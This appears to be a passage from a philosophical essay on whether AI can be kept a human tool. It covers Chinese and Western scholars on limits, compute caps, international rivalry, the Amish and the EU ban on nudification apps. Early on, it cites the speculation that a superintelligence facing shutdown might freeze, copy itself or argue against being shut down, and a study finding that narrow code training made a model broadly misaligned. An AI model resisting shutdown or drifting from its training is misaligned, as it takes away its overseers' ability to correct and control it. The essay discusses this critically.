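Liu thinks of technology as something people direct, but Yang Qingfeng, who wrote the 2021 book on technology with him, thinks that description fits AI less and less. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly, "Rethinking the Continuity View of AI"), Yang (2025) criticizes the assumption that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems to general ones and then to superintelligence, each a better tool than the last. He sees breaks in this development, as the machine stops being a tool and becomes an agent, then produces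 knowledge of its own, and finally changes the way human beings exist.

Yang's most concrete example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots. Its developers trained it on records of robot movements together with images and text from the internet. The model could choose a tool itself, working out which nearby object would serve as an improvised hammer.

Yang takes this as a sign that machines are acquiring a degree of subjecthood. That is a large conclusion, since the robot chose a means but a person had given it the task. Yang acknowledges that many scholars think even general AI would not be a subject, and he calls "quasi-subject" a compromise term. He is openly speculative about superintelligence. He writes that people can throw away a hammer without owing it an explanation, but that a superintelligent system facing shutdown might freeze, copy itself or try to talk them out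 of it.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, object to the tool view even for present systems. They argue that an AI system already carries its designers' culture and biases in its training data and algorithms, so it is not neutral. When developers then train it to follow human values, they add a second layer of values on top of ones they never noticed.

Sun and Wang also think people can come to align with AI, which they call reverse value alignment. People reword their questions to suit a chatbot, get used to how it phrases things, and gradually let it shape their values. There is little evidence for the later stages, but most chatbot users will recognize the first. This is a difficulty for Liu's theory, which depends on the human will controlling technology.

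Yet Sun and Wang ask for more limits than Liu does. They would treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance and build finitude (有限性, from the same word 有限 that Liu uses) into every model. A "decay function" would reduce a model's performance over time until it stopped working. Designers would also restrict what each model could do, cap its size, computing power and use of data, and watch its influence on society for signs of danger. The decay function looks easy to defeat, since an operator could keep a copy of the original model. But the proposal shows that someone can reject instrumentalism and still favour limits. Liu could hardly accept Yang's opposite suggestion, that people may be able to offer a superintelligence only unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God.

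Sun and Wang also cite evidence that present models are harder to steer than they look. In February 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, University College London and other institutions found that a little extra training on computer code could cause a general "moral collapse" in a model that had seemed well aligned.

The result shows that a machine, unlike a hammer, can change far more than its training seemed to call for. A system can therefore be hard to control long before anyone settles whether it is a subject. The result doesn't show a machine forming its own purposes, though, because people chose the extra training.

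Liu would reply that no observation can decide between instrumentalism and its rivals. That protects the general doctrine but doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a particular system will stay within its instructions. She can test the system for this, and the result matters more to her than the doctrine does.

A better reply can be reconstructed from Yang's point that when people say AI plays a supporting role, they are saying how things should be, which may not be how they are. The title of the July 2026 commentary in Qiushi, roughly "Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool", is a statement of this kind. If Liu's instrumentalism is also a rule of this sort, it requires people to build only what they can keep as a tool, and a result like the one from the code study becomes a reason to apply the rule. This makes his position consistent but much stricter than he suggests, because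 it counts against any system that acts on its own for long stretches, including many that companies are keen to sell.

### Rivalry

Even if people have the will to limit AI, a country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Wang Xingfu (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (roughly, "Technical Breakthroughs and Risks in the Age of AI"), describes this competition from China's perspective after DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models. The United States had long dominated AI through its early start and its capital. DeepSeek's models were cheap, capable and free to download, and Chinese cloud platforms and government systems soon adopted them. Wang concludes that AI became a key bargaining chip in geopolitics. A government that sees AI this way will be reluctant to limit its development.

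Sacrifice may not be enough, as a simple example with two countries shows. A country that holds back loses 3 units, and each country that holds back makes both of them safer by 2. If only one holds back, it loses 3 and gains 2, so it ends up worse off by 1, while its rival gains 2 and loses nothing. If both hold back, each loses 3 and gains 4, so both end up better off by 1, but neither can reach that outcome alone, however strong its will.

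Rivalry between countries is a weaker objection to limits when a technology mainly harms the country that uses it. A Chinese city that abolishes its civility code, for example, spares its own residents that harm and loses nothing to a foreign competitor. Rivalry is a serious objection to limits on the most powerful systems, where the danger crosses borders and the advantage is military or economic, but it is a poor reason to keep a local surveillance scheme.

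Yang reports that the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang thinks limiting AI requires global cooperation, which ultimately makes AI development a political problem. Sun and Wang cite a similar judgement by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who said in a 2025 speech that people can no longer stop worldwide work on AI's capabilities but can reduce the risk from its intentions.

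Liu largely concedes the point, which is partly why he prefers steering AI development to halting it. But steering can also put a company at a disadvantage, since one that spends months making a model safer may release it after its competitors. A defender of Liu could add that cooperation is itself a choice, for which countries make concessions such as admitting inspectors or giving up secrets. This is compatible with the choice theory, but its defenders would then have to explain how governments that distrust one another come to share a will.

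If Cugurullo is right that a few powerful interests control the creation and spread of AI, an agreement to limit it would need fewer signatories than people tend to assume. But those who would have to sign may also have the most to gain from the race.

### A standard and someone to apply it

The term "selective" means little unless someone specifies what to select, and Liu leaves the line between governance and manipulation to case-by-case judgement. Two proposals show what a fuller answer might look like.

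The first objection comes from the Dalian philosophers Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*. They test their criteria on the story of Cook Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, in which a butcher carves an ox with such skill that the work nourishes his life. They imagine a smart knife that could detect every joint and cut better than the cook, and ask what it would cost, who would repair it, and whether people would have to haul oxen to a central slaughterhouse to make it profitable. They also ask what the cook would lose in health and satisfaction. An assessment based only on how well the knife cuts would leave out all of these questions.

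Wang and Zhang want such assessments before development goes ahead, with the power to halt some lines of research. They expect engineers, managers and officials to give too much weight to the benefits, and they worry that scholars and the public will raise moral concerns without finding the real problem in the technology. So they want engineers and ethicists to assess projects together, and representatives of the people affected to take part in oversight. They also say a regulator should be suspicious when a new product plainly profits the company but users find it no safer or more convenient, and have to keep handing over personal information and promising not to hold the company liable.

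That sign is more useful than most of what Liu offers. But Wang and Zhang don't say who decides if the engineers want to proceed and the ethicists want to stop. Their demand that AI leave people with a use rests partly on the claim that machines can't, in principle, take over intuition and creative thought, which becomes harder to defend as AI improves. If that claim fails, a society that wants to leave people with work will have to reserve some for them, even where a machine would do it better.

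Anthony Aguirre, an American physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes far more exact limits. He would set hard caps on computation, and has suggested 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. He too wants to develop AI selectively. The caps are meant to prevent systems that combine great intelligence, generality and autonomy, while allowing powerful tools that people control.

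A ceiling on computation needs no theory of human nature. Inspectors can count chips, estimate how much work they do, and check whether a laboratory has exceeded the limit. But computation is only a stand-in for what a system can do. As training methods improve, developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so a ceiling that is safe one year may be too high a few years later. It also does nothing about harmful systems that need little computing power, such as a civility code.

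Unlike Aguirre's ceiling, Wang and Zhang's procedure could deal with the civility code. But the ceiling looks better for a system that people may be unable to withdraw once it exists, because staged review depends on having a next stage at which to correct mistakes.

Liu has a partial answer to who should apply the limits. The re-governance that Liu and Li call for could be combined with the sectoral technocracies of Liu's 2016 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In this reconstruction of his reply, each field would have its own standard and regulator. Doctors and health officials would judge a diagnostic system by what it does for patients, and transport engineers would judge a self-driving car.

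This works less well for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single field. Liu's demand that humans keep the upper hand would have to become an enforceable rule, and a ceiling like Aguirre's is one candidate. Liu would have to be more willing to prohibit things than he was when he dismissed appeals against ChatGPT.

### Limits that come too early

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, has the opposite worry, that governments will limit AI too much. In *中國人工智能立法* (roughly, "China's AI Legislation"), Sun argues that "risk anxiety" pushes people to demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation, as if AI were one thing with one set of dangers. The essay came out of an October 2025 forum at the University of Hong Kong and appeared in the June 2026 issue of *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a Hong Kong journal.

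Sun Xiaoxia splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. He uses 能 (capability) for what a system can do and how fast, and 智 (judgement) for whether it can reason, explain itself, carry knowledge into a new field and correct its own errors. Many current systems have much more capability than judgement. Whether that is dangerous depends on a third element, 事 (the task). An autonomous model that can't explain itself may do little harm in a video game but a lot in a hospital.

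He wants the law to match all three, and sorts uses into four groups:

- In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and the military, capability and judgement must both meet strict safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and proper procedure come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, above a floor that protects copyright, authenticity and workers.

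The rules would also change as systems mature. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by where people use them and how that use affects people's rights. He thinks the Act may regulate immature systems too heavily and highly autonomous ones too lightly.

Liu's case rests partly on probability. He thinks people who fear AI commit the conjunction fallacy, because they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, when several events together are less likely than any one of them. The rule about probability is correct, but regulators usually worry about the chance that at least one harm occurs, since one may be enough to justify a law. If five independent risks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.001 per cent, while the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent.

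Liu could accept most of Sun Xiaoxia's scheme, since he prefers piecemeal reform, which already means avoiding sweeping rules. He could add that limits can be piecemeal too: a government can impose a small one early, see what it prevents and what harm it does, and lift it if it was a mistake. This is hard in practice, since companies that have adapted to a rule may defend it to keep out newcomers, and nobody can easily count the useful products it prevented. Sun Xiaoxia's scheme also has a timing problem, because if lawmakers wait until a system reaches a more dangerous stage, people may already depend on it.

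### Choices and what they cost

Liu's claim that control depends on will and sacrifice is hard to test in general, but particular choices can show how much people gave up and what they gained in return.

In *Mastering Technology*, Pan and Yan (2023) describe how the Amish, a North American Christian group with roots in the European Reformation, decide what modern technology to use. They refuse radio, television and the internet. Around 1910 they banned telephones from the home, but neighbours share one in a shed, often at the end of a lane, and mostly use it for outgoing calls. They may not own or drive cars, but they may ride in other people's for practical reasons. They may use a tractor as a stationary engine in the barn but not in the fields. Offices and workshops can use a "plain computer", which runs on batteries and handles text, tables and drawings but has no internet, games or video.

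Two values guide these decisions: separation from the surrounding world and *Gelassenheit*, a spirit of yielding, humility and simplicity. The Amish reject the public electricity grid partly because it would tie them to outsiders and bring in other temptations. In 1968 dairy companies began to require farmers to store milk in large cooled tanks with automatic stirring. Amish farmers depended on selling milk, but they kept the ban on the grid by powering the cooling with diesel engines and the stirrers with batteries.

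The Amish give up convenience, some income and a good deal of personal freedom to limit their use of technology. When one farmer used a tractor in his field, a bishop told him to cut back on machinery or leave. Still, these limits have lasted for more than a century, during which the Amish have grown from about 6,000 people to 370,000. This is good evidence for Liu's view that people can control technology if they accept the sacrifices.

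Pan and Yan attribute the Amish success to values, which they distinguish from social means of control such as law and politics. That distinction seems too sharp, because the Amish also have written rules, their own schools and bishops who enforce discipline. Pan and Yan agree that other societies can't simply copy Amish values, which come from a particular religion and history. The example is also hard to apply to AI, because the Amish control what enters their own communities and leave outsiders to develop the technology. It shows that a group can refuse to use a technology, but not that anyone can stop its development.

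The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of people, is a limit imposed by law on a much larger society. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Europe gave up little, because the apps' purpose is itself harmful and few people outside the trade will miss them. It also didn't have to worry about losing a race, since having more of these apps would give it no advantage. The ban is too recent for anyone to say how well it works, but foreign websites and software that people can run at home will probably be the hardest to control.

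The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). Legislators acted quickly against a product with few defenders but gave industry more time where compliance would cost it more. This is roughly what Liu's theory predicts, though it is less encouraging than the Amish example.

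A company could try to limit its own model, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The model would probably still be of some use to hackers, because much of hacking takes ordinary skill in programming and reasoning, and a model without those skills would have little commercial value. If the company published the model's trained parameters, others could try to train the missing material back in.
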